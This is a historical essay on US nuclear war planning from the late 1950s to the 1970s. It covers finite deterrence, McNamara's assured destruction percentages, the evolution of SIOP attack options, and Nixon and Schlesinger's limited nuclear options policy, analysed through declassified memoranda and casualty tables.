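The Chiefs knew that the plan exceeded the fallout limits. Even so, Brigadier General W. R. Peers, who headed their liaison group in Omaha, had told them that it achieved the objectives of the guidance and "is in conformance with it". On 19 June, after two days of briefings, they approved SIOP-63 without revision. They asked General Power to keep looking for a different assignment of weapons that would meet the limits, and the Joint Staff was to examine the limits themselves. If the Chiefs raised the permitted dose, a later plan could comply without causing less fallout.

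## Setting force size by assured destruction percentages

The staff in Omaha assigned targets to every aircraft and missile the commands offered, so nobody could use the war plan to decide how many the country should buy. In the late 1950s, the Navy proposed a method for deciding this. McNamara rejected it in 1961, but two years later he and his civilian analysts were using a similar method.

### The Navy's case for a small force

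In December 1957 Rear Admiral Roy Johnson's planning group argued that the United States could deter an attack through the "assured delivery of rather few weapons". The group estimated that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred. *How Much is Enough?* (Burr, 2009) traces how Admiral Burke built a policy on this idea, which a naval commander named "finite deterrence" in 1959. Burke wanted a fixed list of targets: the control centers of the Soviet government and Communist Party, and the main industrial areas. Most of the weapons would be Polaris missiles on submarines that the Soviet Union could not find, so a president would not have to rush his decision for fear of losing them. Burke admitted that the attack would kill a lot of people, but he thought an attack on Soviet bases, with large weapons exploding at ground level, would kill many more.

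The Navy counted 232 targets. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* points out that fewer than fifteen submarines, with sixteen missiles each, could have carried that many warheads. The Navy estimated that it needed about 45 submarines, since some would always be in port or in transit. In early 1960 Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, heard that destroying the 232 targets would destroy "all of Russia". By his account, when he asked why the country also needed bombers, land-based missiles and overseas bases, he was told that this was "someone else's problem".

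The Air Force replied that the Navy had planned only for retaliation. In January 1961 General David Burchinal, one of its senior planners, told the Air War College that finite deterrence was only "part of a strategy." He thought Moscow would most fear losing its military forces, and that threatening only cities was an "open strategic invitation" to attack American allies. He had a point, since Moscow might doubt that a president would destroy Soviet cities over an invasion of West Germany when he could expect to lose American cities in return. Johnson's group had recommended larger conventional forces for such cases.

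McNamara largely sided with the Air Force. In September 1961 he told Kennedy that a minimum deterrent could not destroy the Soviet forces still able to hit the United States, and would not deter attacks on allies. But General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, complained in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS* (1961) that the force in McNamara's draft largely contradicted McNamara's rejection of minimum deterrence. McNamara also supported 41 Polaris submarines, about as many as Burke had wanted.

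### The standard and its changing percentages

McNamara sent the president a memorandum every year on the strategic forces he proposed to buy. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor* describes the test McNamara used in 1961. He assumed a well-executed Soviet attack with little warning, then estimated what percentage of various Soviet targets the surviving American weapons would destroy. In 1963 he began to rely mainly on one version of this test, *assured destruction*. The force had to be able to absorb a first strike and still destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society. He defined this level of destruction by shares of the Soviet population and industry.

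The shares changed over the years. The first set below is from *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson* (1963), in which the budget director used figures from McNamara's draft of November 1963. McNamara gave the second set in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. The third is from the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft about missile defense. The last is from *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by Alain Enthoven, who had run McNamara's Systems Analysis Office, and his colleague Wayne Smith. The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarizes the book.

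| Date | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1963 | 30% (68 million) | 50% |
| December 1964 | 25% (55 million) | more than two-thirds |
| December 1966 | about 20–30% | 50% |
| 1971, looking back | 20–25% | 50% |

The 55 million in the second row is a quarter of 220 million people, but in the same memorandum McNamara calculated the damage for a population of 240 million.

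### Where the curve flattens

To calculate the damage, the analysts assigned one-megaton warheads to Soviet cities in whatever way would kill the most people. They counted only the warheads delivered after all losses. The first four columns below are from McNamara's 1964 memorandum, and the last two follow from them.

| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Population killed | Industry destroyed | Added deaths per 100 warheads (millions) | Added industry per 100 warheads (points) |
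|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 21 | 15 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 11 | 4.5 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 6.5 | 0.75 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 2.3 | 0.25 |

Enthoven and Smith published a later version of this table, with the same figures McNamara had used in his public statement to Congress in January 1968. In this version, 100 warheads would kill 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry, while 200 would kill 21 percent and destroy 72 percent. The estimates had risen by several points in about three years, but adding warheads still brought sharply diminishing returns.

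Enthoven and Smith counted in "equivalent" megatons, which adjust for the fact that blast damage grows more slowly than yield. The usual method is to raise a weapon's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds. A 100-kiloton warhead counts as about 0.22 equivalent megatons, so ten of them count as more than two one-megaton warheads.

The returns diminish because the analysts targeted the largest cities first. By the Pentagon's count, the ten largest Soviet cities held 8 percent of the population and 25 percent of industrial capacity, and the 150 largest held 27 percent and 69 percent. Beyond about 850 warheads, the analysts were aiming at towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

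McNamara put the start of "rapidly diminishing returns" at about 400 warheads. This is right for industry, since the next 400 warheads add only three percentage points to the share destroyed. Deaths don't level off as sharply at that point. McNamara wrote that going from 400 warheads to 800 raises the share of the population killed by only about ten percentage points, but those ten points represent another 26 million people.

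### Why a quarter of the population

McNamara wrote that the question of how much destruction deterrence required "cannot be answered precisely", but that it seemed "reasonable" to assume that destroying a quarter of the Soviet population and two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough. He cited no evidence about Soviet leaders. Enthoven and Smith called the percentages the secretary's judgment, which the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

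The percentages match the curve of diminishing returns and the shares of population and industry in the target cities much better than they match any theory of what Soviet leaders feared. By straight-line interpolation in the table, about 330 warheads would kill a quarter of the population and about 240 would destroy two-thirds of industry, both just before the point where McNamara saw returns falling quickly. In the same memorandum, he compared the cost of attacking 150 cities with different weapons, and he said these cities held a quarter of the population and two-thirds of industry.

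The industrial percentage may also have depended on how analysts measured industry. In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), McNamara explained that they had stopped giving extra weight to war industries. That weighting had made small attacks appear to destroy a great deal, because war industries were concentrated in a few places. The new measure lowered the estimated damage at every level of attack. By December 1966 the standard was back to half of industry. If the change of measure was the reason, the standard fell without any new evidence about what would deter the Soviet Union.

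The percentages of 1963 matched the force that McNamara already wanted. An unsigned White House paper in State Department records (1963), probably by Kaysen, gives the estimates from McNamara's August draft. Under pessimistic assumptions, a force with 1,200 Minuteman missiles (the main land-based type) would kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 51 percent of industry. McNamara was proposing that number of Minutemen, and his standard in November was 30 and 50 percent. The analysts may have chosen the standard first, but the White House reviewer was suspicious and expected Enthoven to answer his criticism by changing "the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures".

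Gordon also objected that the analysts had assumed the worst plausible value for six factors at once, including Soviet defenses, the size of the Soviet force and the reliability of American missiles. Even if each worst case were as likely as the expected one, all six would occur together only one time in 64. This calculation assumes that the six are independent, but an intelligence error about one Soviet program could easily extend to others. Under expected conditions, he found, the United States could meet the standard without any Minutemen.

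Burr suggests that the Cuban missile crisis may have influenced McNamara's thinking about small forces. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every Soviet missile in Cuba, and the risk that even one would survive helped dissuade Kennedy from an air strike. The crisis suggests that the prospect of losing far less than a quarter of the population can deter a government, though one case cannot establish what percentage would deter Soviet leaders. Payne (2012) criticizes the whole method for giving an "apparent mathematical precision" to the question of how much is enough.

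### A ceiling on the services' requests

Once McNamara had a fixed task, he could compare the costs of the weapons that might do it. In 1964 he calculated the five-year cost of attacking 150 Soviet cities with only one type of weapon.

| Weapon | Number needed | Cost, existing Soviet defenses | Cost, improved Soviet defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman | 540 launchers | $2.6 billion | $4.5 billion |
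| Polaris | 640 missiles | $4.0 billion | $6.2 billion |
| B-52 with a new short-range missile | 160 aircraft | $1.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| The Air Force's proposed new bomber | 100 aircraft | $6.0–7.2 billion | $16–18 billion |

The new bomber was the most expensive choice in either case, and McNamara refused to build it. He also argued that the missiles already authorized could kill 105 million people if the United States aimed all of them at cities after a Soviet first strike. Adding the bombers would raise industrial destruction by only a percentage point or two. The Air Force could still ask for more missiles, but it had to explain what they would do that the authorized forces could not. McNamara held the Minuteman force at 1,000, which Burr describes as a compromise with the Air Force, which had wanted many more.

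For fiscal years 1967 to 1971, the services proposed strategic programs costing $50.5 billion, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. Assured destruction does not explain all of the difference. More than half of it was the Army's $12.7 billion plan to deploy the Nike-X missile defense, which McNamara rejected mainly because the Soviet Union could offset it by building more missiles for less than the defense would cost.

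The ceiling was also much higher than the standard required. By McNamara's own figures 540 Minutemen could do the job, yet he kept 1,000 of them, 656 Polaris missiles and several hundred bombers. The White House reviewer compared his proposals over three years:

| Year of proposal | Main justification | US missiles proposed | Soviet targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Controlled counterforce | 1,987 | 1,775 |
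| 1962 | Limiting damage to the United States | 2,163 | 1,510 |
| 1963 | Assured destruction | 1,972 | 1,540 |

One explanation, he wrote, was that McNamara thought these numbers were the lowest the services would accept. If so, the standard gave McNamara a public reason to stop at a total that had largely been settled by bargaining.

The assured destruction standard could also justify buying more weapons. McNamara insisted that the country must have an assured destruction capability whatever it cost, so a possible Soviet missile defense became an argument for new weapons. In the 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he recommended replacing Polaris on 31 submarines with Poseidon missiles, which carried several separately aimed warheads, at a cost of $3.2 billion over five years. The number of submarines stayed the same while the number of warheads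 grew. Soviet civil defense could raise the requirement too. According to 1964 estimates, the United States would need about 560 delivered warheads instead of 330 to kill a quarter of the Soviet population if the Soviet Union built fallout shelters for everyone.

### The difference between buying and aiming

McNamara and his advisers developed assured destruction to decide how large a force to buy. It was not an instruction to aim that force at cities, and the SIOP's targets remained mainly military. Schlesinger's later figure, destroying 70 percent of the war-supporting economy, was instead meant for the planners.

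In the August 1963 draft, the Pentagon expected the force with 1,200 Minutemen, including its aircraft, to destroy 215 urban-industrial targets, 649 urgent military targets and 367 other military targets. Cities accounted for about one target in six. In 1964 McNamara told Johnson that aiming everything at cities would be a poor use of the force if deterrence failed, because the United States would then want to destroy Soviet weapons before they could be launched. A Pentagon synopsis, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, records that he labeled his strategy "damage limiting" that year, with assured destruction as its first objective.

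Many people nevertheless mistook the budgeting measure for the war plan, partly because McNamara repeated the percentages to Congress every year and said much less in public about targets. In the mid-1970s, a joint congressional committee heard that the country was moving from a declared policy of "mutual assured destruction" to one of flexible response or limited nuclear war. Someone who knew only the declared policy could easily conclude that the United States had until then planned to attack only cities.

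McNamara estimated that if American missiles had already struck Soviet cities, bombers would kill about as many people through fallout from attacks on military targets as by bombing the remaining cities.

Assured destruction also gave a president no guidance for a war that had already begun. McNamara dealt with that case under damage limiting. In 1965 he estimated that a Soviet first strike ten years later would kill 130 to 135 million Americans if the United States kept to its approved programs. Spending another $35.7 billion on defenses and more missiles might reduce deaths to between 50 and 80 million, unless the Soviet Union responded by building more weapons. These estimates helped him decide what to buy, but they gave commanders no basis for deciding which targets to strike first, which to spare or when to stop.

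## Dividing the plan into options, 1961–1964

Assured destruction helped McNamara decide which forces to buy, but Kennedy also needed to know what attacks he could order. On 13 September 1961 General Lemnitzer briefed him on SIOP-62 and told him that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". The Joint Chiefs of Staff had provided for using it either in retaliation or preemptively, with different missile targets for each case. To order a smaller attack, the president would have to cancel parts of the full one.

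Kennedy could, for example, order his commanders not to attack cities directly, but Lemnitzer advised him not to expect much from this. The staff had no "effective mechanism for rapid rework" of the plan once the order went out. Because most of the aiming points were military and many lay near cities, the Soviets might be unable to distinguish an attack on military targets from a total one, even if Washington told them which it was. Fallout would still kill many millions, so Lemnitzer saw "little practical meaning" in such a limit "as a humanitarian measure".

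Pentagon estimates support Lemnitzer on the last point. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) cites a 1962 projection of 70 million Soviet deaths from a strike on military and urban-industrial targets. The Defense Department expected 55 million from a strike on military targets alone, with weapons exploding at ground level. But his argument applied to SIOP-62 with the cities removed. An attack designed to be small from the start could have been easier to recognize and much less deadly.

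### Kaysen's small strike

Eight days before the briefing, Kaysen had sketched such an attack. The Soviet Union was threatening Western access to West Berlin, and American plans called for larger and larger ground operations to reopen it. If these failed, the next step was the SIOP. Kaysen asked whether killing more than a third of the Soviet population was an appropriate response to the defeat of three divisions in Germany. The Soviets would also see such a large nuclear force coming and launch some of their own weapons.

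His alternative was a surprise first strike on the bombers and intercontinental missiles that could reach the United States. He ruled out American missiles as too few and unreliable, and worked out how many bombers the first wave would need.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Count 46 bomber home bases, 26 staging bases and 16 aiming points at missile sites | 88 aiming points |
| Leave the staging bases for about an hour later | 62 aiming points |
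| Send 21 bombers to two neighboring targets each | 41 bombers |
| Allow for 25 percent losses on the way | 55 bombers |

The bombers would fly low across the border at many points where American intelligence thought Soviet air defenses were weakest. They would drop all their bombs within fifteen minutes. With the bombs exploding in the air, Kaysen expected fewer than a million Soviet deaths and perhaps not many more than 500,000. The United States would keep most of its force in reserve and tell Khrushchev that Soviet cities were safe only as long as he spared American ones.

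Kaysen called the sketch crude and wanted the military to study it properly. He assumed that a third of the bombers could hit two targets each, but his plan required 21 of the 41 arriving bombers to do so, which is about half. If only a third could, the raid would need 47 bombers to arrive and about 63 to set out.

The allowance for losses was also too simple. If each of the 55 bombers has a 75 percent chance of arriving, 41 arrive on average, but some may have the same assignment while other assignments go uncovered. Suppose each bomber has fixed targets and the 14 spares duplicate 14 of the 41 assignments. The raid then completes about 33 assignments on average and misses about eight. Spares could complete more by taking over from bombers that turned back early, but only if their crews found out in time.

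Missing even one base could be disastrous, because Kaysen assumed that a Soviet medium bomber carried two one-megaton bombs and calculated that a few megatons on American cities could kill between 5 and 13 million people. He estimated that the Soviet Union had at most eight intercontinental missile sites, of which the United States could target only four at the time. About 25 more aiming points, at missile sites threatening Western Europe, would have to wait for later attacks. Alternatively, the threat to Soviet cities might deter Moscow from using those missiles, though America's allies would have borne most of the risk.

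Kaysen acknowledged that the raid could fail, but argued that the choice might be between this attack and SIOP-62 rather than between this attack and none. That argument is strong if the president has already decided to start a nuclear war, but weaker if having a less terrible plan makes him more willing to start one.

According to Kaysen, military planners expected the Soviets to attack cities whatever the United States did, so they saw little reason to be selective. Some also feared that Moscow would learn of a more flexible plan and be more tempted to attack. Kaysen complained that nobody had seriously considered whether Soviet targeting might depend on American targeting.

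Kennedy took up several of Kaysen's points. According to the National Security Archive, he asked whether an attack could leave out cities and government centers, and whether a limited first strike was feasible. General Taylor, his military representative, sent on the president's questions for General Power in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*. One was whether commanders could vary the planned strikes without "dangerous confusion". The same day, Taylor summarized Kaysen's paper for Kennedy in a memorandum printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*. He wrote that nobody could hold back selected strikes by the alert force once it had launched. After a surprise attack, Kennedy would therefore have had only minutes to decide whether to spare the cities.

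### The May memorandum and the Chiefs' reply

Pentagon civilians had been working on the problem since the spring. The memorandum that Ellsberg drafted and Gilpatric sent in May 1961 proposed making it possible to spare particular countries, keeping a reserve out of the first attack, and avoiding cities and government centers. Sparing the government would leave someone in Moscow who could agree to stop fighting.

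The Chiefs replied in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15* (Lemnitzer, 1961). They agreed that the United States should control its response better and avoid destruction that did not serve the aims of its attacks. But they thought that a policy of controlled response and "negotiating pauses" would weaken deterrence and make defeat more likely. They argued that it would work only if the enemy and nuclear-armed allies could fight the same way. A commander who waited to find out what the Soviets intended might lose the initiative, and many options could confuse people in the worst conditions the country had ever faced. A plan, they wrote, "must not exceed the capacity of man for its execution". In September Lemnitzer repeated the passage on simplicity to Kennedy almost word for word.

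The worry about confusion was reasonable, because a president cannot choose among options if he is dead or his orders do not get through. The Chiefs were also right that Moscow might not reciprocate. But that was a reason to keep enough weapons in reserve to threaten Soviet cities, not a reason to attack those cities at the outset.

McNamara put aside the draft national security policy that had accompanied the memorandum, because he expected it to cause six to eight weeks of argument inside the Pentagon. He pursued many of the same ideas through the guidance for SIOP-63. In August the Chiefs sent him divided views on that guidance. In October he gave them a new draft, written mostly by Enthoven, and they issued the final text on 27 October, according to the Office of the Historian.

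### Three tasks and five options

The guidance divided targets into three tasks. Task I covered the forces that could deliver nuclear weapons, but not the national military command centers. Task II covered other military targets outside major cities, such as tactical air bases and transport. Task III covered military targets inside cities, along with government centers and selected industries. Planners had to limit harm to people and industry in the first two tasks.

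The five options combined these tasks with two situations: American preemption, and retaliation on tactical warning.

| Option | Situation | Tasks carried out at once | Tasks held for possible later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Preemption | I | II and III |
| II | Preemption | I and II | III |
| III | Retaliation | I | II and III |
| IV | Retaliation | I and II | III |
| V | Retaliation | I, II and III | None |

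The numbered options in SIOP-62 had been only launch schedules. A president could now order a preplanned attack that left out cities, used only the alert force, or spared individual countries.

The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff said the plan had as many as 4,000 courses of action. Its history does not explain the count, but a few choices can produce a large number. If a president could spare any combination of eight countries, five options would give 5 × 2⁸, or 1,280, possible orders, even without counting different launch times. Most of these would be slight variations on the same five attacks, so the total is little help in judging whether any of them was small.

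### How the priorities favored the full attack

The rule that put option V ahead of sparing a country also put it ahead of the other options whenever they competed for forces. For example, a bomber that can carry only one bomb might be assigned an airfield under option IV and a different target under option V. A small bomb would be enough for the airfield and would spare a nearby town, but the option V target needs a large one. Under the rule, the planner loads the large bomb, which makes option IV deadlier.

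The Chiefs had good reason to protect option V. After a surprise attack, the United States might have few weapons left and little time to use them, and deterrence depended on its ability to retaliate even then. But the rule meant the smaller options had to use whatever arrangements suited the largest one.

Planners assigned forces to Option III last because the Chiefs considered it unlikely that anyone would use it, a doubt Lemnitzer shared. Yet Taylor's 1964 review describes the option's purpose as retaliation for an "ambiguous attack on an apparently limited scale", which would have given a president an especially strong reason for restraint.

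The rule for Task III was also confusing. The staff had to set aside enough forces to do significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. The Chiefs specified that this figure set only the size of the force, not its targets. A planner could therefore aim at selected factories and government offices, as Task III required, but he had enough forces to wreck whole cities and orders to achieve as much as possible with them.

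The civilians' request for a reserve had little effect. The staff wrote that it had too few missiles to hold any back, because it needed them early against Soviet nuclear forces. The United States would have had its best reserve in a preemptive attack, when some bombers meant for urban targets could wait, depending on how well the first strikes went.

Communications remained a serious weakness. The staff's historians expected a nuclear attack to badly damage or destroy centralized control. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, who had been Power's deputy, doubted that commanders could rely on the existing systems and preferred to trust each commander to do his best with what he had. Parker's successor agreed that the systems were weak but pointed to the services' efforts to strengthen them. McNamara hoped that a selective American attack would give the Soviets a reason to spare American cities, but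 nobody knew whether they would.

### What remained in 1964

By the time Taylor, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, circulated the review of the SIOP-64 guidance in June 1964, the tasks had become Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, but the five options remained. According to the review, choosing an option meant releasing some of the planned strikes and withholding the rest, which a commander could release later. Every option therefore allowed nearly the whole attack. A president could approximate a full preemptive strike by ordering option II and immediately releasing the forces reserved for attacking cities.

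The reviewers wanted to keep the options that initially left out cities. They argued that attacking cities in every option would remove any selectivity and could make the destruction of American cities automatic. But Taylor asked whether military targets should still come first and whether the plan should put more effort into urban and industrial targets. One question he had set for the review was whether Task Charlie should aim for "a maximization of population casualties".

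The required damage was still high. The guidance set a goal of 90 percent for most targets and said that damage at any one aiming point should not exceed 95 percent, except for targets of the highest priority. The National Security Archive treats 95 percent as the requirement for the highest-priority targets, although the wording is closer to a ceiling that did not apply to them. Either way, planners could assign more weapons to these targets. The reviewers doubted that the extra damage was worth the effort and suggested clearer instructions.

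The stated aims of option V were to destroy the bloc's will and ability to wage war, to end the enemy's position as a major industrial power, and to secure a favorable balance of power after the war. A separate study for the Joint Staff found that carrying out the existing guidance would also destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable society". This finding described the plan's effects rather than its aims, but it used the same standard as McNamara's assured destruction.

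For China, the reviewers changed the standard to fit the available weapons. Killing 30 percent of the 709 million Chinese, or about 213 million people, would have taken an "exorbitant weight of effort", because 84 percent of them lived in the countryside. The reviewers then considered a standard of killing 30 percent of the urban population and destroying half of industrial capacity. By their population figures, that meant about 34 million deaths. Option V met this standard, and the reviewers concluded that it would leave China no longer viable. They did not explain why five-sixths fewer deaths would have the same political effect.

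They also suggested specifying, for each country, the percentage of floor space to damage and the number of cities to put at risk. If the Chiefs had accepted this, a figure meant only for sizing the force would have become part of its targeting instructions.

### The size of the smallest attack

The released review does not give weapon counts for the options. According to the National Security Archive, however, the smallest attack in the SIOP in 1969, a preemptive strike on nuclear forces, used about 1,750 weapons. Presidents had gained a choice of targets, but even this option was about as large as the attack Kennedy could have ordered at short notice in 1961, when the entire SIOP-62 alert force carried 1,685 weapons. By comparison, Kaysen had proposed a first wave against 62 aiming points.

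Even the protection for the Soviet leadership had weakened by the late 1960s, when Task Alpha included missile strikes on political and military headquarters in Moscow and Beijing. A president could withhold these strikes, and in 1968 State Department officials suggested to the Joint Staff that he should, so that the United States would "have someone to talk to".

McNamara later told his biographer, Deborah Shapley, that he and the president had known roughly how to cut back the strikes, but conceded that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives". Cutting the strikes further than the five options allowed would have meant improvising during a war, over communications that Parker did not trust.

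## Writing limited nuclear options under NSDM-242

On 27 January 1969, a week after taking office, Richard Nixon heard a briefing over lunch at the Pentagon on SIOP-4, the war plan then in force. Burr (2005) writes in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* that the attack options startled Nixon and Kissinger, who thought them useless in a crisis over Europe, the Middle East or Asia. A year later Nixon asked publicly whether a president facing a nuclear attack should have only one choice, "the mass destruction of enemy civilians". The first SIOP written to give presidents smaller attack options took effect on 1 January 1976, more than a year after Nixon resigned.

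### The attacks on offer in 1971

Like SIOP-63, SIOP-4 had five attack options. Burr gives their size in 1971:

| Attack | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | Nuclear forces and top command centers | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive | The same, plus other military targets outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive | All of these, plus targets in cities | 4,200 | 6,500 |
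| Retaliatory | Nuclear forces, command centers and other military targets outside cities | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | All of these, plus targets in cities | 4,000 | 6,400 |

Leaving cities out of the preemptive attack saved few weapons, because many of the installations in cities stood close together. The full attack covered almost three times as many installations as the attack on military targets but needed only a fifth more weapons.

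The choices had also shifted toward larger attacks. The 1971 list lacks SIOP-63's option to retaliate against nuclear forces alone and adds a full preemptive attack. The smallest attack had grown from about 1,750 weapons in 1969 to 3,200. The later count includes the separately aimed warheads that the United States had begun to put on its missiles, which probably explains much of the growth. The Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, from June 1973, put the smallest option in recent versions of the plan at 2,500 warheads. The group may have used a later revision or counted differently.

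### Seven years from the briefing to the plan

Kissinger was the main advocate of limited nuclear options. In 1969 he asked for options for smaller attacks that would make American threats more believable. The Joint Chiefs argued that the SIOP was fine as it was and that changing it would weaken it. Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" on the covering memorandum. He flew to Omaha in March 1970 to learn more, but General Bruce Holloway, the commander of SAC, reported afterward that his briefers had deliberately avoided "certain aspects of the SIOP". In July Kissinger called the plan a "horror strategy" and asked Nixon to order a study, but Nixon showed little enthusiasm.

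A few weeks later Defense Secretary Melvin Laird commissioned his own analysis. Officials who drew on it concluded in a January 1972 report that American forces "cannot destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear delivery capability". This undercut the main reason for the SIOP's size, since the plan aimed most of its weapons at military targets partly to protect American cities.

The same month, Laird asked John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, to lead a panel on nuclear targeting. By July the Foster panel had divided attacks into major, selective and limited ones. It also proposed that in an all-out war the United States try to reduce the enemy's remaining military power and ability to recover. Philip Odeen, who followed the work for Kissinger, thought it had too little detail on limited attacks. He wanted to go ahead anyway, because he thought the policy had for too long been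 "out of the President's control".

Kissinger ordered an interagency review in February 1973, again under Foster. Three men served as defense secretary that year, and each had to examine the new ideas, according to the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff. On 9 August Kissinger told a meeting of senior officials that it was "the height of immorality" to have no option except killing 80 million people. The director of the Joint Staff warned that new options could take up to two years to plan. Kissinger wanted the Chiefs to start planning as though the president had already approved the options. Nixon signed NSDM-242 on 17 January 1974, and Schlesinger issued the first NUWEP on 3 April.

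The Chiefs' instructions reached the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff in Omaha on 15 July. To free its 326 people for SIOP-5, the staff had extended the old plan with partial updates, a method its historian compared to patching an inner tube. It had also installed a larger computer. The staff recorded that SIOP-5 was still much harder to plan than SIOP-4, but it finished the work in less than eighteen months. Most of the delay had come earlier in Washington, where Nixon took five years to sign a directive.

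### What Nixon and Schlesinger ordered

Nixon's directive called for a "wide range of limited nuclear employment options" that would show both determination and restraint. Defense Secretary Schlesinger set out the rules in the *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (NUWEP), which his office issued in 1974. If deterrence failed, the first aim was *escalation control*, which meant persuading the enemy to stop before the war became total.

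If Soviet forces were overrunning an American ally, the United States would strike the forces involved, within limits that Moscow could recognize, such as a single region. It would hold back the weapons aimed at things Soviet leaders valued far more. These weapons would have to survive a long war, so that the president would not use them early for fear of losing them. The United States would also spare the Soviet high command and its sensors and communications, so that Soviet leaders could see the limits of the attack, restrain their own forces and negotiate. They would then have to decide whether their original goal was worth the losses still to come.

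Schlesinger's guidance had four classes of attack:

| Class | Planned in | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack options | The SIOP | Massive attacks on the Soviet Union or China and their allies, with or without the targets needed for economic recovery |
| Selected attack options | The SIOP | Parts of the military attack in a major option, such as Soviet naval bases |
| Limited nuclear options | Regional and other commanders' plans | Generally small attacks on fixed targets |
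| Regional nuclear options | Regional and other commanders' plans | Attacks on advancing enemy forces, normally with weapons already in the region |

The war plan now had separate major options for the Soviet Union and China, so an attack on one no longer had to start from a plan for attacking both. Schlesinger also told planners that they might have to sacrifice some effectiveness to make withholds possible, a change from the priorities of SIOP-63.

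Schlesinger also defined which targets counted as urban, for plans meant to spare cities. A target was urban if it lay in a major urban area of at least 100,000 people, or if attacking it would do moderate damage to 10 percent or more of such an area's residential floor space. Reviewers could check a plan against that rule, although Schlesinger allowed exceptions where following it would seriously weaken the attack.

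The purpose of the reserve was less clear. Planners had to set aside some weapons that could be fired only with explicit authorization from the president or defense secretary. The interagency group wanted them mainly to prevent nuclear blackmail after a major war, but it also wanted to use them in limited attacks, which would leave fewer for the postwar reserve.

### Seventy percent of the economy

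If the United States could not control escalation, it aimed to come out of the war more powerful than its enemy. Planners therefore had to plan to destroy, "under all conditions of war initiation", the resources that the Soviet Union or China would need to recover. They had to plan to destroy enemy nuclear and conventional forces only as far as was practicable with the weapons available.

Schlesinger gave the recovery goal four requirements, to be met in each country:

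- moderate damage to facilities making up about 70 percent of the war-supporting economy
- at least one weapon on an industrial facility in each of the top 250 Soviet and top 125 Chinese urban areas, ranked by economic worth
- at least one weapon on major centers of government
- attacks on any other targets critical to recovery, including military ones

The second requirement alone could take 375 weapons. It also covered 100 more Soviet cities than McNamara's cost comparison of 1964.

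The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine* (1977) that assured destruction in the late 1960s had also required destroying 70 percent of the war-supporting economy, which produced less than a third of Soviet industrial output. Such an attack would therefore have removed less than a quarter of output, and the studies behind NSDM-242 had concluded that it would not cripple the economy. To prevent recovery, planners would have to hit more kinds of industry than before.

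Combining this list with a policy of restraint made sense because the factories and government offices were the hostages in escalation control, and the threat to destroy them had to be frightening. But the aim of preventing recovery set no obvious limit on the list, since almost any power station, railway or repair shop could help a country rebuild. A draft of the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *NSDM 242 Targeting Study* (1975) said that with enough forces, "more targets can be usefully added to the list", and that a smaller force could meet Nixon's objective by covering fewer targets. The objective therefore did not determine how long the list should be. The draft predicted that the targets would change but that the total number of aiming points would not change materially.

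The same officials hoped the new policy would reduce the "moral onus" of American nuclear doctrine. The new plan would not target the urban labor force, which the old plan had targeted to some extent. They admitted that substantial numbers of people would still die unless the Soviet Union or China evacuated its cities.

The first SIOP based on NSDM-242 reduced expected Soviet deaths by only about two percent, because most of the population lived near the targets. This estimate appeared in a Pentagon report that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, sent the president in 1977 with *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*. In 1972 planners had expected 82 million Soviet deaths in the largest exchange. If the two percent applied to that figure, the new policy would have spared about 1.6 million people.

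### What planners called limited

The selected attack options were smaller than the major ones but still large. One was an attack on the Soviet nuclear forces that threatened the United States. It covered missile sites, submarine and bomber bases, warhead stores, warning sensors and command centers, but no targets in major cities. The president could withhold the strikes on the national leadership and the sensors. If he did not, the attack would destroy the people and equipment that escalation control depended on.

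To prevent waste, Schlesinger normally capped damage expectancy at 90 percent for each aiming point and told planners to look for a better use for any weapon that added little. But in a fully prepared attack on Soviet nuclear forces, they had to assign at least one warhead to every missile site and every bomber or missile-submarine base, even where they expected little damage.

He gave limited nuclear options three purposes: to show that a local conflict touched vital American interests, to gain or increase military superiority in that conflict, and to answer a limited nuclear attack. The first two can conflict, because a few weapons may be enough to send a message, but stopping an army may take attacks on airfields, roads, depots and headquarters over a wide area.

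According to Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the military proposed to answer a Soviet invasion of Iran by using nearly 200 nuclear weapons against military targets in the Soviet Union near the Iranian border. Kaplan writes that Kissinger asked the briefers whether they were out of their minds and whether they really considered this limited. The story cannot be checked against the Pentagon's 1977 papers because censors removed the descriptions of individual options from the released versions.

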